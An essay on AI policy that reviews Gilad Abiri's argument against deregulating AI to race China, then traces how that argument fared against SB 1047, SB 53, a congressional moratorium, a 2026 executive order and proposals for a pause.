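A government can make some of the most important safety decisions without China's agreement, by regulating its own companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that fear of losing to a rival has persuaded officials to give up such rules. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are in a race, but thinks deregulation would help them win only if three assumptions were true.

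The first assumption is that moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules gains at most a few months' advantage. The second is that rules slow companies down a lot. He argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and says environmental standards helped create the electric car companies Tesla and BYD. The third is that a faster, less regulated industry makes a country safer. Abiri expects it to make the country less safe, at first through better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation, then through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through AGI that nobody can control.

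His point about short leads can also support the other side. If America is only three months ahead, even a modest delay might seem dangerous. A rule that adds six weeks to every release would cut that lead roughly in half. Whether the loss would grow depends on how companies build models. If they can train the next model while officials test the last one, every release slips by the same six weeks and the lead shrinks only once. But if each model has to help build its successor and can't start until it passes its tests, the delays would add up to 24 weeks over four generations. Recursive self-improvement therefore strengthens the deregulators' argument, and it also makes Abiri's fear of uncontrollable AI more pressing.

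The comparison with cars is weaker. Much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation concerns pollution, and a carmaker that falls six months behind can recover. The deregulation is also not obviously mutual, despite Abiri's title, because Chinese regulators check models before release. Chinese companies have caught up anyway, which supports his claim that rules need not slow an industry much.

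### Whether the China argument decided anything

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the bill on safety tests for powerful models, in August 2024, despite the venture capitalists' warnings about China. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that only the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because AI was so important to American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

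Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He may have worried about China privately, but his state depended so heavily on these companies that he had plenty of other reason to listen to them. Anthropic told him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Amodei was as worried about China as anyone in the industry.

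A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has since passed a similar law, and from 2028 Illinois will require outside audits of the most advanced models. All three laws came after DeepSeek's R1 made the China argument much more vivid.

The argument failed even more clearly in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without the ban, the country would lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1. Many senators who thought America was in a race with China evidently cared more about protecting children or their states' powers.

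Since then, companies and investors have spent more on making the case. The American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". These funders presumably believe the argument persuades voters or legislators, at least sometimes. It probably works best on undecided people. If so, its influence would show up more in weaker bills and bills that are never introduced than in famous vetoes.

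Opponents of regulation made the China argument again in May 2026, when the White House postponed an executive order on AI safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment replied that such an order wouldn't hurt American competitiveness, since Chinese AI companies had taken off after Beijing regulated them. Trump issued an order on AI security on 2 June, which was probably the postponed one. If so, the argument delayed the order by a few weeks and may have weakened it, since the order set up a "voluntary framework" that the government has not published.

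The "voluntary" framework was stricter in practice than the word suggests. The Center for American Progress describes it as a secret licensing system. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The administration exempted Chinese open models from the framework, so American models faced tighter restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones did. When officials were frightened enough of a particular model, they restricted it despite their worries about China. They would hardly have done so if they believed that a few weeks' delay could lose the race.

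The China argument has worked better against a pause, which is a much bigger step. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this means America would consider pausing if China agreed to do the same. Trump's objections went further. He told the UN General Assembly that month that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he would presumably have said so even if China had offered to stop. Bessent could have tested his claim two weeks later by asking He Lifeng in New York whether China would pause if America did, but neither government has reported that he asked.
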